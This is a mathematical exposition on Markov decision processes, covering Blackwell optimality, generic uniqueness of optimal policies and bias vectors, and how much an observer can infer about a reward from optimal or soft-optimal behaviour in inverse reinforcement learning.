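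At $\gamma=0$ only the immediate reward counts, so the equation becomes $R(s,\pi(s))=R(s,\pi'(s))$. This gives a simple test for uniqueness. If a reward function assigns different numbers to the actions in each state, there is exactly one Blackwell-optimal policy, whatever the transition probabilities. No such test works at a fixed discount factor. For example, the reward $(0.9,0,1)$ has three different entries but produces a tie at $\gamma=0.9$.

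In the three-number example, the Blackwell ties form the line $a=b=c$, while the ties at any fixed discount factor fill a plane, so Blackwell ties are rarer. However, a unique Blackwell-optimal policy can change under an arbitrarily small change in the reward, whereas a unique optimal policy at a fixed discount factor stays the same for all nearby rewards. For example, staying is the only Blackwell-optimal policy for $(1,0,1)$, but going is the only one for $(1,0,1+\delta)$ with any $\delta>0$.

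Such jumps also occur only on a negligible set of rewards. The difference between two policies' values has an expansion in powers of $1-\gamma$ whose coefficients are linear functions of the reward. The first coefficient that is not identically zero determines the sign of the difference near $\gamma=1$ at every reward where it is nonzero. In the example this coefficient is $a-c$. The rewards at which some such coefficient vanishes lie in a finite union of hyperplanes. Outside these hyperplanes, a sufficiently small change in the reward leaves the Blackwell-optimal policy unchanged.

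### No single discount factor is close enough to one

For every reward, there is a discount factor above which the set of optimal policies never changes. The three-number example shows that no single discount factor works for almost every reward.

If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$, a tie has probability zero at any fixed discount factor. But with probability one third, $a$ lies between $b$ and $c$, and the optimal policy then switches at some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

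The switch happens at

$$\gamma^*=\frac{a-b}{c-b}.$$

It comes after a given $\gamma_0$ when $a$ lies in the last part of the segment from $b$ to $c$, which has length $(1-\gamma_0)|c-b|$. The average distance between two independent uniform numbers is $1/3$, so

$$\Pr(\text{the switch comes after }\gamma_0)=\frac{1-\gamma_0}{3}.$$

| $\gamma_0$ | Chance that the optimal policy has yet to switch |
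|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.33% |
| 0.999 | 0.033% |

The probability tends to zero but is positive for every $\gamma_0$ below 1. The rewards that have not yet switched fill two open wedges between the tie plane for $\gamma_0$ and the plane $a=c$. A nonempty open set is neither null nor meagre, so the stronger claim fails in both senses of "almost every". The wedges narrow as $\gamma_0$ rises, and each reward lies outside them once $\gamma_0$ is close enough to 1.

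The difficulty disappears if we consider only rational discount factors. There are countably many of them, so the union of their tie planes is null and meagre. Almost every reward therefore has no ties at any rational discount factor. When $a$ lies between $b$ and $c$, a tie still occurs, but almost surely at an irrational $\gamma$.

The same problem arises in any MDP with a reward for which one policy is uniquely optimal at $\gamma_1$ and another is uniquely optimal at $\gamma_2$. Each policy remains uniquely optimal at its discount factor for all rewards in a small ball around the original, so every reward in the ball has a tie between optimal policies at some discount factor between $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$.

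In the example, at least, an agent that uses the optimal policy for $\gamma_0$ forever loses little reward. It loses $|a-c|$ per step if the optimal policy switches at a discount factor above $\gamma_0$, and nothing otherwise. The loss is at most $(1-\gamma_0)|c-b|$, and its average over uniform rewards is $(1-\gamma_0)^2/12$. For $\gamma_0=0.9$, this average is about 0.0008 per step.

### The Blackwell discount factor

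Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor $\gamma_{\mathrm{bw}}$ of an MDP as the smallest number such that, at every discount factor above it, the optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. The existence proof shows that $\gamma_{\mathrm{bw}}\le\bar\gamma<1$. Given an upper bound on $\gamma_{\mathrm{bw}}$, we can find a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving an ordinary discounted problem with a discount factor above that bound. Previous methods were more complicated. One uses linear programming over power series, and another solves a nested sequence of equations with three linear programs at each stage.

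In the three-number example, $\gamma_{\mathrm{bw}}$ equals $\gamma^*$ if $a$ lies strictly between $b$ and $c$, and 0 otherwise. The table above therefore also gives the probability that $\gamma_{\mathrm{bw}}$ exceeds $\gamma_0$ for a random reward.

Knowing when a particular Blackwell-optimal policy becomes permanently optimal is not enough, because another policy may still tie with it later. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with a single choice among three actions, whose values are

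$$1,\qquad 6\gamma-8\gamma^2,\qquad \tfrac{8}{3}\gamma-\tfrac{16}{9}\gamma^2.$$

The first action is optimal up to $\gamma=1/4$, the second from $1/4$ to $1/2$, and the first again from $1/2$ onwards. The value of the third action rises to 1 at $\gamma=3/4$, matching the value of the first action, and then falls. An algorithm that solves the problem at $\gamma=3/4$ could therefore return the third action, which is not Blackwell-optimal, so $\gamma_{\mathrm{bw}}$ is $3/4$ rather than $1/2$.

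For almost every reward, this kind of tie, where two values touch without crossing, does not occur. Let $D_\gamma$ be the difference between the visit distributions of two policies, starting from a state where they choose different actions. If their values touch at $\gamma$, both $D_\gamma\cdot R$ and its derivative with respect to $\gamma$ are zero. These two linear equations in $R$ are normally independent, so for each $\gamma$ their solutions form a subspace with two dimensions fewer than the full space. Letting $\gamma$ vary adds back only one dimension. The equations can coincide at finitely many values of $\gamma$, which adds finitely many hyperplanes. (If $D_\gamma$ points in the same direction for all $\gamma$, the two values agree either always or never, so they cannot touch at an isolated point.) The set of rewards for which two values touch without crossing is therefore null and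 nowhere dense, and for almost every reward $\gamma_{\mathrm{bw}}$ is the point of the last switch, or 0 if there is none.

Grand-Clément and Petrik also derive an upper bound on $\gamma_{\mathrm{bw}}$. This may seem to conflict with the example, where $\gamma_{\mathrm{bw}}$ can be arbitrarily close to 1, but their bound depends on the precision of the numbers in the MDP. They assume that all rewards and transition probabilities are fractions with a common denominator $m$, and that the numerators of the rewards are at most $r_\infty$ in absolute value. For an MDP with $|S|$ states they prove that $\gamma_{\mathrm{bw}}<1-\eta$, where

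$$\eta=\frac{1}{2N^{N/2+2}(L+1)^N},\qquad N=2|S|-1,\qquad L=2|S|\,r_\infty\, m^{2|S|}\,4^{|S|}.$$

In the proof, clearing the denominators in the equation $V^\pi_\gamma(s)=V^{\pi'}_\gamma(s)$ gives a polynomial equation in $\gamma$ with integer coefficients. This polynomial always has a root at $\gamma=1$. A 1979 theorem by Rump gives a minimum distance between distinct roots of such a polynomial, so every other root is at least that far from 1.

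Only finitely many reward functions have values with a given denominator and maximum size, so a discount factor slightly above the largest $\gamma_{\mathrm{bw}}$ among them works for them all. As the denominator increases, this largest $\gamma_{\mathrm{bw}}$ approaches 1.

The bound is very loose in small cases. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are multiples of 0.1 between 0 and 1, the formula gives $\eta\approx 4\times10^{-23}$. A direct calculation gives a much tighter bound. When there is a switch, $1-\gamma_{\mathrm{bw}}=|c-a|/|c-b|$, which is at least 0.1, so $\gamma_{\mathrm{bw}}$ never exceeds 0.9, the value it takes for the reward $(0.9,0,1)$.

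Even so, the general bound is useful in theory. The number of digits needed to write $1-\eta$ grows polynomially with the size of the MDP, so linear programming can find a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time. Grand-Clément and Petrik warn that policy iteration, another standard algorithm, may be slow at discount factors this close to one. They suggest that tighter bounds are possible for particular MDPs. Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan later gave further complexity guarantees in a 2025 paper on computing Blackwell-optimal policies with rational functions.

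Estimating the rewards from data raises a different problem. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) notes that the threshold $\gamma_{\mathrm{bw}}$ is discontinuous in the MDP. Changing the reward from $(1,0,1)$ to $(1,0,1.001)$ raises the threshold from 0 to about 0.999.

### Where average and Blackwell optimality agree

The average criterion has no generic uniqueness theorem like the one for discounted rewards. In the three-number example, suppose that $c>a$ and that the agent goes with some probability $p>0$ at each step. It eventually leaves state 0 and then earns $c$ forever, so its long-run average is $c$ and its policy is average-optimal, however small $p$ is. This holds for all rewards in the half-space $c>a$, so neither uniqueness nor determinism is generic for average-optimal policies. The average is also discontinuous in $p$, since it is $a$ at $p=0$ and $c$ at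 every positive $p$.

Deterministic average-optimal policies can also be non-unique. Turner gives an environment in which every policy leads to the same long-run behaviour, so all policies are average-optimal, but only one is Blackwell-optimal for the reward he considers.

The long-run behaviour is generically unique. Turner works with rewards on states and describes this behaviour by the long-run fraction of time the agent spends in each state, starting from a given state. These fractions are the limit of $(1-\gamma)$ times the visit distribution as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and their dot product with the reward is the long-run average reward.

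Proposition F.281 of Turner's thesis applies to any set of these long-run distributions. It states that, for almost every reward function, some Blackwell-optimal policy produces a distribution in the set if and only if the set contains an average-optimal distribution.

1. Deterministic policies produce finitely many long-run distributions. Two different ones have the same average only for rewards on a hyperplane, so for almost every reward exactly one of them is average-optimal.
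2. A Blackwell-optimal policy exists for every reward, and it is average-optimal.
3. Its long-run distribution must therefore be the only average-optimal one.

Turner states the result in terms of measure, but the exceptional reward functions lie in a finite union of hyperplanes, so they are also nowhere dense. The same proof works for rewards on state-action pairs if we count the fraction of time spent on each pair. In the three-number example, the exceptional plane is $a=c$. At $(1,0,1)$, ending up in state 1 is average-optimal, but no Blackwell-optimal policy that starts in state 0 ends up there.

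Corollary F.283 extends the agreement to orbits. The orbit of a reward consists of all rewards obtained by permuting its values among the states. For almost every reward, average and Blackwell optimality agree on long-run behaviour for every member of its orbit. There are at most $|S|!$ permutations and each preserves volume, so the rewards whose orbit contains an exception form a finite union of null sets. The exceptions include some simple rewards, such as certain ones that are 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere.

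Turner uses the corollary to extend a theorem about average-optimal policies to discount factors near 1. An orbit is finite, so one discount factor can be close enough to 1 for all its members, but how close it must be depends on the orbit.

### When the bias is unique

The average ignores what the agent earns before it settles down, and the bias records it. For the best policies, the two quantities satisfy the average-reward version of Bellman's equation:

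$$\rho+u(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,u(s')\Big].$$

A solution consists of a single number $\rho$, the best long-run average reward, and a bias vector $u$. Choosing a maximising action in each state gives an average-optimal policy. Adding the same constant to every entry of $u$ gives another solution, so $u$ can be unique only up to an additive constant.

The equation requires the best average to be the same from every start. This fails in the three-number example when $a>c$, because the agent cannot get back from state 1 to state 0. To repair this, give state 1 a second action, "return", which earns $e$ and leads to state 0. With $x=u(1)-u(0)$, the equation becomes

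$$\rho=\max(a,\;b+x)=\max(c,\;e-x).$$

Suppose staying in state 0 gives the highest average reward, so that $a$ exceeds both $c$ and $(b+e)/2$, the average from moving back and forth. Then $\rho=a$, and the only solution is $x=e-a$. But if $a=c$ and both exceed $(b+e)/2$, every $x$ from $e-a$ to $a-b$ is a solution. With $a=c=1$ and $b=e=0$, for example, $x$ can be any number from $-1$ to $1$. Staying forever is then equally good in either state, and the equation doesn't determine how much better it is to start in one than in the other.

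Akian, Gaubert and Hochart (2016), in *Generic Uniqueness of the Bias Vector of Finite Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove that this kind of non-uniqueness is exceptional. Their theorem covers games in which one player minimises the payments and another maximises them, each with full information about the past. An MDP is the special case in which the minimising player never has a choice. They fix the transition probabilities and the original payments, then add a number $h(s)$ to every payment in state $s$. They assume that the equation has a solution for every $h$, or equivalently that the best long-run average doesn't depend on the starting state for any $h$. The bias is then unique up to a constant for all $h$ outside a finite union of lower-dimensional subspaces (possibly shifted away from the origin). The exceptional $h$ therefore form a null, nowhere dense set. In the four-number example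 with $a=c=1$ and $b=e=0$, this set is the line $h(0)=h(1)$ in the plane of possible $h$.

For an MDP, the proof starts by writing the best average as the maximum of finitely many affine functions of $h$. Each function corresponds to a policy and a set of states in which the agent can remain forever. Except where two different functions tie, only one long-run distribution attains the maximum, and an earlier theorem by Akian and Gaubert then implies that the bias is unique. For a two-player game, the same argument shows that the solutions form finitely many parallel lines, which come from the minimising player's policies. A separate theorem shows that the set of solutions is connected, so there is only one line.

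*Generic uniqueness of the bias vector of mean payoff zero-sum games* (Akian, Gaubert and Hochart, 2014) proves an earlier version of the theorem, in which every payment varies separately. For an MDP, this means varying the reward of each state-action pair. The exceptions again lie in a finite union of subspaces of codimension one. The later theorem shows that varying the payments state by state is enough to avoid these exceptions.

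The standard policy iteration algorithm for such games, due to Hoffman and Karp, can cycle forever when the bias is not unique. Akian and colleagues show that, under a somewhat stronger solvability condition, it terminates for generic payments. They also show how to avoid the exceptional payments by adding $\varepsilon$ to the payments in the first state, $\varepsilon^2$ in the second, and so on. As $\varepsilon$ varies, the perturbed payments trace a curve that meets any given hyperplane only finitely often, so they avoid all the exceptions once $\varepsilon$ is positive and small enough.

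### Can a learner certify the best policy?

Boone and Tuynman analyse a further difficulty, which arises when a learner must estimate an MDP from experience. They assume the MDP is communicating, which means the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. The learner tries actions, observes noisy rewards and transitions, and may stop at any time to name a policy. For any chosen error probability $\delta$, the policy it names must be optimal with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the true MDP is.

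Their answer depends on what they call Bellman-optimal policies. In a communicating MDP, these are the average-optimal policies whose own average and bias satisfy

$$\rho^\pi+u^\pi(s)\ge R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,u^\pi(s')\quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

Every Blackwell-optimal policy has this property, but other policies may have it too. Boone and Tuynman prove that a learner can meet the error requirement and be sure of stopping in finite time exactly when the Bellman-optimal policy is unique. The condition is the same whether the learner is looking for an average-optimal or a Blackwell-optimal policy.

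The plane $a=c$ shows why a unique Blackwell-optimal policy is not enough. Take the four-number example with $a=c=1$ and $b=e=0$. The only Blackwell-optimal policy is to stay in whichever state the agent starts in, since any move costs one unit. But three policies are Bellman-optimal:

- stay in both states;
- stay in state 0 and return from state 1;
- go from state 0 and stay in state 1.

If $a$ is slightly larger than $c$, the second policy is the only Blackwell-optimal one, and if $c$ is slightly larger, the third policy is the only one. The learner cannot establish from any finite amount of noisy data that $a$ and $c$ are exactly equal, so it can never rule out that one of these policies is better.

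The general proof that uniqueness is necessary uses the same idea. If a learner can certify a policy in some MDP, that policy must remain optimal in all sufficiently similar MDPs, because they produce similar data. Boone and Tuynman take a Bellman-optimal policy under which the agent ends up in the same set of recurring states from every starting state. They subtract a small amount from the reward of every action the policy doesn't take, then change the transition probabilities slightly so that the agent can reach every state from every other. This makes the policy the only average-optimal one. If there are several Bellman-optimal policies, at least two of them allow this construction, so no single policy is optimal in all nearby MDPs.

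For the other direction, they show that a unique Bellman-optimal policy stays unique within a certain distance of the true MDP, provided no possible transition becomes impossible. They give a formula for a safe distance. The learner can stop once its margin of error is smaller than this distance for the estimated MDP.

Even without a certificate, a learner can make good guesses. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm, HOPE, treats policies as tied when their estimated averages are within a tolerance of each other, and then compares their biases. The tolerance after $t$ steps is $t^{-1/4}$, which tends to zero more slowly than the estimation error, so HOPE eventually treats policies as tied exactly when their true averages are equal. The probability that it recommends a wrong policy tends to zero in every communicating MDP, including those with $a=c$, although it cannot always detect when its recommendation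 has become correct.

When rewards depend on the state and the action, Boone and Tuynman's uniqueness condition holds for almost all rewards. They do not discuss this, but their lemmas imply it. Let $\pi$ be a policy with a single set of recurring states. Its average and bias depend only on the rewards of the actions it takes. If $\pi$ does not take action $a$ in state $s$, then $R(s,a)$ appears only on the right-hand side of the inequality above, so equality holds only on a hyperplane of rewards. There are finitely many such hyperplanes, and outside them, if $\pi$ is Bellman-optimal, all its inequalities for untaken actions are strict. Boone and Tuynman's lemmas show that at least one Bellman-optimal policy always has a single set of recurring states, and that it is the only Bellman-optimal policy if these inequalities are strict. The condition therefore fails only on a null and nowhere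 dense set of rewards. In the four-number example, this set lies within the hyperplanes $a=c$, $2a=b+e$ and $2c=b+e$.

For almost every reward, then, the learner stops in finite time, but no single bound on this time holds for almost all rewards. The margin of error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of observations, and the safe distance is proportional to the smallest gap. So if $a$ and $c$ differ by $\delta$, Boone and Tuynman's stopping rule needs on the order of $1/\delta^2$ observations, or about a million when $\delta = 0.001$.

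### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

A Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist when the transition probabilities aren't fixed. In a robust MDP, the decision-maker knows only a set of possible transition probabilities and judges each policy by its worst case. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) constructs a robust MDP with no Blackwell-optimal policy. It has two actions, and the boundaries of their sets of possible transition probabilities cross infinitely often. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the worst case moves along these boundaries, and the better action changes infinitely many times. The worst-case values are not rational functions of $\gamma$, so the argument that counts their zeros doesn't apply.

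A weaker guarantee holds if the worst-case transitions can be chosen separately for each state and action from a compact set. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that there is then a deterministic policy such that, for any $\varepsilon>0$, its worst-case value times $1-\gamma$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for all discount factors $\gamma$ close enough to 1. Blackwell-optimal policies exist if the sets are polyhedra, or belong to a much wider class that includes nearly all the sets used in practice. If the possible transitions for different actions in the same state depend on one another, even an average-optimal policy may not exist.

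## What behaviour reveals about the reward behind it

The theorems so far start from a known reward and describe the optimal policies. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer instead watches an agent and tries to work out its reward. Biologists have used it to study animals, and engineers use it to learn a reward from demonstrations when they can't write one down. The observer has to assume some rule that connects rewards to behaviour, for example that the agent is optimal.

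Even if the rule is correct and the observer knows the whole policy, many rewards usually fit. An invariance class is a set of rewards that an observer cannot tell apart using a given kind of evidence. These classes differ greatly between an exactly optimal agent and one that chooses with some randomness.

### Changes that preserve the ranking of policies

Four kinds of change to a reward never affect which of two policies is better:

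- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- A constant shift adds the same number to every reward.
- Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, takes any function $\phi$ of the state and adds $\phi(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\phi(s')$ to $R(s,a)$.
- Redistribution over next states applies to rewards $R(s,a,s')$ that depend on the next state. It changes these numbers but keeps their average for each state and action.

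Scaling multiplies all values by the same factor, and redistribution leaves them exactly as they were, because only the averages affect expected return. For shaping, add up the extra terms along a run:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\phi(s_t)-\gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1})\big]=\phi(s_0).$$

Every term except the first cancels. The value of every policy from state $s$ therefore rises by the same amount, $\phi(s)$, so the differences between policies don't change. A constant shift by $k$ is the special case in which $\phi$ equals $k/(1-\gamma)$ in every state.

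In the three-number example, shaping turns $(a,b,c)$ into

$$\big(a+(1-\gamma)\phi_0,\;\; b+\phi_0-\gamma\phi_1,\;\; c+(1-\gamma)\phi_1\big).$$

Both $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ cancel when we substitute this into $g=a-(1-\gamma)b-\gamma c$. For example, with $\gamma=0.9$, $\phi_0=0$ and $\phi_1=10$, the reward $(1,0,1)$ becomes $(1,-9,2)$. Going now gives a reward of $-9$, then $2$ at every later step, but $g$ is still $0.1$.

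The shaping terms form a subspace of dimension $|S|$, the number of states, because different functions $\phi$ give different terms. To prove this, suppose that some $\phi$ gives zero for every state and action. Then $\phi(s)$ always equals $\gamma$ times an average of values of $\phi$, so the largest absolute value of $\phi$ is at most $\gamma$ times itself and must be zero. If at least one state offers a choice, there are more state-action pairs than states, so the rewards that differ from $R$ by shaping form a flat set of lower dimension, which is null and nowhere dense. With ten states and four actions in each, this set has dimension 10 in a 40-dimensional space. In the three-number example it is a plane parallel to the tie plane, with one such plane for each value of $g$.

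Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the shaping directions as perpendicular to the polytope of visit distributions, so moving the reward along them leaves the differences in value between policies unchanged. No other directions have this property from every starting state. If all policies have the same value $\psi(s)$ from each state $s$, then Bellman's equation gives $R(s,a)=\psi(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\psi(s')$ for every action, which is a pure shaping term. All policies are therefore optimal only when the reward is pure shaping.

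Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the list above is complete. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ only by shaping, positive scaling and redistribution. This holds for every reward, with no exceptional set. Geometrically, value is a linear function on the polytope of visit distributions, and two linear functions that order its points the same way must be positive multiples of each other, up to an added constant.

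Redistribution accounts for most of the freedom when rewards depend on the next state. With ten states and four actions, such a reward has 400 entries. Redistribution can change it in 360 independent directions and shaping in another 10, which leaves 30 that affect the ranking. For rewards on state-action pairs, redistribution is not possible, and the same 30 directions remain after shaping.

### An optimal policy narrows the reward down to a cone

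Suppose the observer knows the set $O(s)$ of all optimal actions in each state $s$. The rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

$$R(s,a)=\psi(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\psi(s')-\sigma(s,a),$$

where $\psi$ is any function of the state, $\sigma(s,a)$ is zero for the actions in $O(s)$, and $\sigma(s,a)$ is any positive number for the others. Here $\psi$ is the optimal value and $\sigma(s,a)$ is the loss from taking action $a$ once. Every choice of $\psi$ and $\sigma$ works, because $\psi$ then solves Bellman's equation and the actions in $O(s)$ are the ones that attain the maximum. Skalse and Abate prove an equivalent statement for every reward, including those with ties.

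These rewards form a cone, since multiplying one of them by a positive number gives another. The dimension of the cone is the number of free parameters in the formula, which is $|S|$ from $\psi$ plus one from $\sigma$ for each state-action pair that is not optimal. If every state has exactly one optimal action, this total equals the number of state-action pairs, so the cone has the full dimension of the reward space and is open.

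By the uniqueness theorem, this is the situation for almost every reward, so a unique optimal policy leaves the reward very ambiguous. Small enough changes to the reward do not alter the optimal policy, so the observer cannot detect them. Each deterministic policy has its own cone of rewards that the observer cannot tell apart. With ten states and four actions, there are $4^{10}=2^{20}$ cones, so learning which one contains the reward gives the observer at most 20 bits of information about 30 real numbers.

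In the three-number example, the observer learns only the sign of $g$. An agent that stays could have the reward $(1,0,1)$, which makes staying slightly better, or $(1000,0,0)$, which makes it much better.

To construct a reward that fits a policy, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, suggest giving the observed action in each state any positive reward and every other action zero. This works if the positive reward is the same in every state, but it can fail otherwise. For example, the reward $(0.01,0,1)$ has this form for an agent that stays, but going is far better because it leads to state 1, where the reward is large.

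An optimal policy usually doesn't fix the ranking of the other policies either. The three-number example doesn't show this because it contains only one choice. In the one-state MDP with three actions that earn $x$, $y$ and $z$, the first action is best under both $(1,0.99,0)$ and $(1,0,0.99)$, but the second action is nearly as good under the first reward and worthless under the second, and the reverse is true of the third action. Seeing the agent take the first action therefore doesn't help an observer predict what it would do if that action became unavailable.

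Skalse and Abate measure such disagreements with a family of distances called STARC metrics. Their standard version removes the shaping and redistribution from each reward, scales the remainder to length one, and takes half the Euclidean distance between the results. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. For the three-action example, removing the shaping means subtracting the average of $x$, $y$ and $z$ from each. The rewards for which the first action is best then fill a 120-degree wedge of a plane, so two of them can be almost 0.87 apart.

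### Ties can make the reward easier to identify

Each additional optimal action lowers the cone's dimension by one, because it forces one more entry of $\sigma$ to be zero. An observer who sees all the optimal actions can therefore best identify the exceptional rewards of the uniqueness theorem.

The three-action example has three cases:

| Optimal actions | Rewards that fit | What remains unknown besides a constant shift |
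|---|---|---|
| First only | $x>y$ and $x>z$ | The scale, and how $y$ and $z$ compare |
| First and second | $x=y>z$ | The scale |
| All three | $x=y=z$ | Nothing |

An observer who sees two optimal actions can rank all policies, because only one action is worse. In a general MDP, the extreme case is when every action is optimal in every state. The cone then shrinks to the subspace of shaping terms, and the observer knows that all policies are equally good.

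This advantage disappears if the agent picks one optimal action and never shows the others. An agent that always takes the first action could have the reward $(1,0,0)$ or the tied reward $(1,1,0)$, and these have different optimal policies. Skalse and Abate prove that the full set of optimal actions is the only evidence of this type that determines the optimal policies for every reward. But the failures all involve ties, so an observer who assumes there are no ties will still be right for almost every reward.

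### A soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to shaping

A soft-optimal agent maximises its expected discounted reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus at each step is a positive number $\alpha$ times the entropy $-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is zero for a deterministic choice and largest when all actions are equally likely. Many algorithms use soft-optimality as a rough model of people, who tend to choose good actions but not reliably.

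Let $V(s)$ be the best possible total of reward and bonus from state $s$, and let $Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$. The best action probabilities are proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\alpha},\qquad V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

Every reward has exactly one soft-optimal policy, and it gives every action a positive probability. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

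$$R(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The last two terms are a shaping term with $\phi=V$. The observer knows $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$, so only the shaping term is missing.

Cao and colleagues prove that the policy gives no information about $V$. Replacing $V$ in the formula with any function $v$ of the state gives a reward that has the same soft-optimal policy and has $v$ as its value function. When we put this reward into the equation for $V$ and set $V=v$, the right-hand side becomes $\alpha\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{v(s)/\alpha}$, which equals $v(s)$ because the probabilities sum to one. The equation has only one solution, for the same reason that Bellman's equation does, so $v$ is the value function.

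With $k$ actions in each state, a reward has $k|S|$ entries. The policy gives only $(k-1)|S|$ independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state sum to one. The remaining $|S|$ numbers are the values of $v$.

This result holds for every reward, including rewards with ties. If rewards are drawn from a distribution with a density, the set of rewards that fit a given soft-optimal policy has probability zero. However, if the density is also positive everywhere, the set of rewards that fit a given deterministic optimal policy has positive probability.

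The three-number example shows what the observer gains. State 1 has only one action, so there is no entropy bonus there and $V(1)=c/(1-\gamma)$. In state 0,

$$\alpha\log\pi(\text{stay})=a-(1-\gamma)V(0),\qquad \alpha\log\pi(\text{go})=b+\frac{\gamma c}{1-\gamma}-V(0).$$

Multiplying the equation for going by $1-\gamma$ and subtracting it from the equation for staying removes $V(0)$:

$$\alpha\big[\log\pi(\text{stay})-(1-\gamma)\log\pi(\text{go})\big]=a-(1-\gamma)b-\gamma c=g.$$

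A soft-optimal agent's choice probabilities therefore reveal $g$ itself, while an optimal agent's choice reveals only the sign of $g$. The probabilities below use $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=1$.

| Reward $(a,b,c)$ | $g$ | Optimal choice | Probability of staying if soft-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 0.1 | Stay | 88.8% |
| (0.9, 0, 1) | 0 | Either | 83.5% |
| (0.8, 0, 1) | −0.1 | Go | 77.8% |
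| (0, 5, 0) | −0.5 | Go | 55.9% |

The soft-optimal agent usually stays even when going is better, because staying lets it choose again at the next step and earn another entropy bonus. Its most common action therefore isn't always the better one, but the formula still gives the correct value of $g$.

In practice, an observer has to estimate the probabilities, which is hard when $\alpha$ is small. If $\alpha=0.01$ and the reward is $(1,0,1)$, the agent goes with probability about $4\times10^{-44}$. After watching a million choices without seeing it go, the observer can conclude only that $g$ is probably above 0.013, although its true value is 0.1. As $\alpha$ tends to zero, any fixed number of choices reveals less and less about $g$ beyond its sign.

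Entropy is not the only bonus with this property. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that the reward is identifiable up to shaping for any strictly convex penalty on the action probabilities whose slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. The infinite slope keeps every probability positive. Without it, the agent might never take some action, and the observer would learn only that its reward is below some threshold. (Training language models with a KL penalty, which discourages them from departing from a reference model, leads to a similar formula.)

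### Comparing other kinds of evidence

Observers may have evidence other than a policy, such as a person's judgements about which of two recorded runs is better. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats each kind of evidence as a function $f$ from rewards to data. This function partitions the space of rewards into classes, where two rewards are in the same class if $f$ gives the same data for both. One kind of evidence is at least as informative as another if each of its classes lies inside a class of the other.

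The same comparison shows whether the evidence is good enough for a particular purpose. For computing an optimal policy, for example, the ambiguity is harmless if all rewards in a class have the same optimal policies.

The table gives the results for unlimited data, with rewards that may depend on the next state. It leaves out changes to the reward on transitions that can never occur. In "noisy" comparisons, the log-odds of preferring one run to another are proportional to the difference in their returns.

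| Evidence | What remains unknown | What it gives in the three-number example, starting from state 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of runs | Nothing | $a$, $b$ and $c$ |
| Optimal values $Q^*(s,a)$ | Redistribution | $a$, $b$ and $c$ |
| Exact returns of complete runs | Shaping with $\phi=0$ at every start | $a$ and $b+\gamma c/(1-\gamma)$ |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal $\phi$ at every start | $g$ |
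| Soft-optimal policy | Shaping and redistribution | $g$ |
| Preferences between lotteries over complete runs | Shaping with equal $\phi$ at every start, and scaling | Sign of $g$ |
| Set of all optimal policies | Position within a cone | Sign of $g$ |

The result in every row holds for all rewards, not just almost all. We need genericity only to say how large a typical class is, as with the cones for optimal policies.

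Noise can make comparisons more informative. A judge who never makes mistakes shows which of two runs is better but not by how much. If the judge makes mistakes more often when the returns are close, the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the difference. This requires knowing the form of the noise and having enough repeated comparisons to measure the frequencies.

Perfect comparisons may not even be enough to find an optimal policy. Suppose one action earns $x$ for certain, another earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the run ends after either. Knowing that $0<x<1$ is enough to rank all the possible runs, but the best action depends on whether $x$ is above 1/2. For most of the other sources that Skalse and colleagues consider, the ambiguity is harmless if the observer only wants an optimal policy for the same environment.

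Two sources can also be incomparable, meaning that each distinguishes some rewards that can't be told apart using the other. Skalse and colleagues show that combining two such sources always reduces the ambiguity, although most sources from a single environment leave the same ambiguities. Observing the agent in several environments is more promising, and some of the theorems about almost all environments concern this case.

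### Parts of the environment the agent never visits

A soft-optimal agent in a finite MDP takes every action with positive probability, so its runs eventually cover every state it can reach. An observer who sees only these runs, and not the full policy, therefore misses only what the agent would do in unreachable states. Skalse and colleagues prove that the runs determine the reward up to shaping, redistribution and changes to unreachable transitions.

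An optimal agent's runs leave much more of the reward undetermined. Take the four-number example, in which state 1 also has a "return" action that earns $e$, and suppose that $a=1$, $b=0$ and $\gamma=0.9$. If the agent starts in state 0 and always stays, an observer learns nothing about which action it would choose in state 1. The observer can infer only that going to state 1 is no better than staying in state 0, so $c$ is at most about 1.11 and $e$ at most about 2.11, and either could be arbitrarily negative. Skalse and colleagues say that, in general, rewards in unvisited states can vary freely as long as actions leading there don't become optimal.

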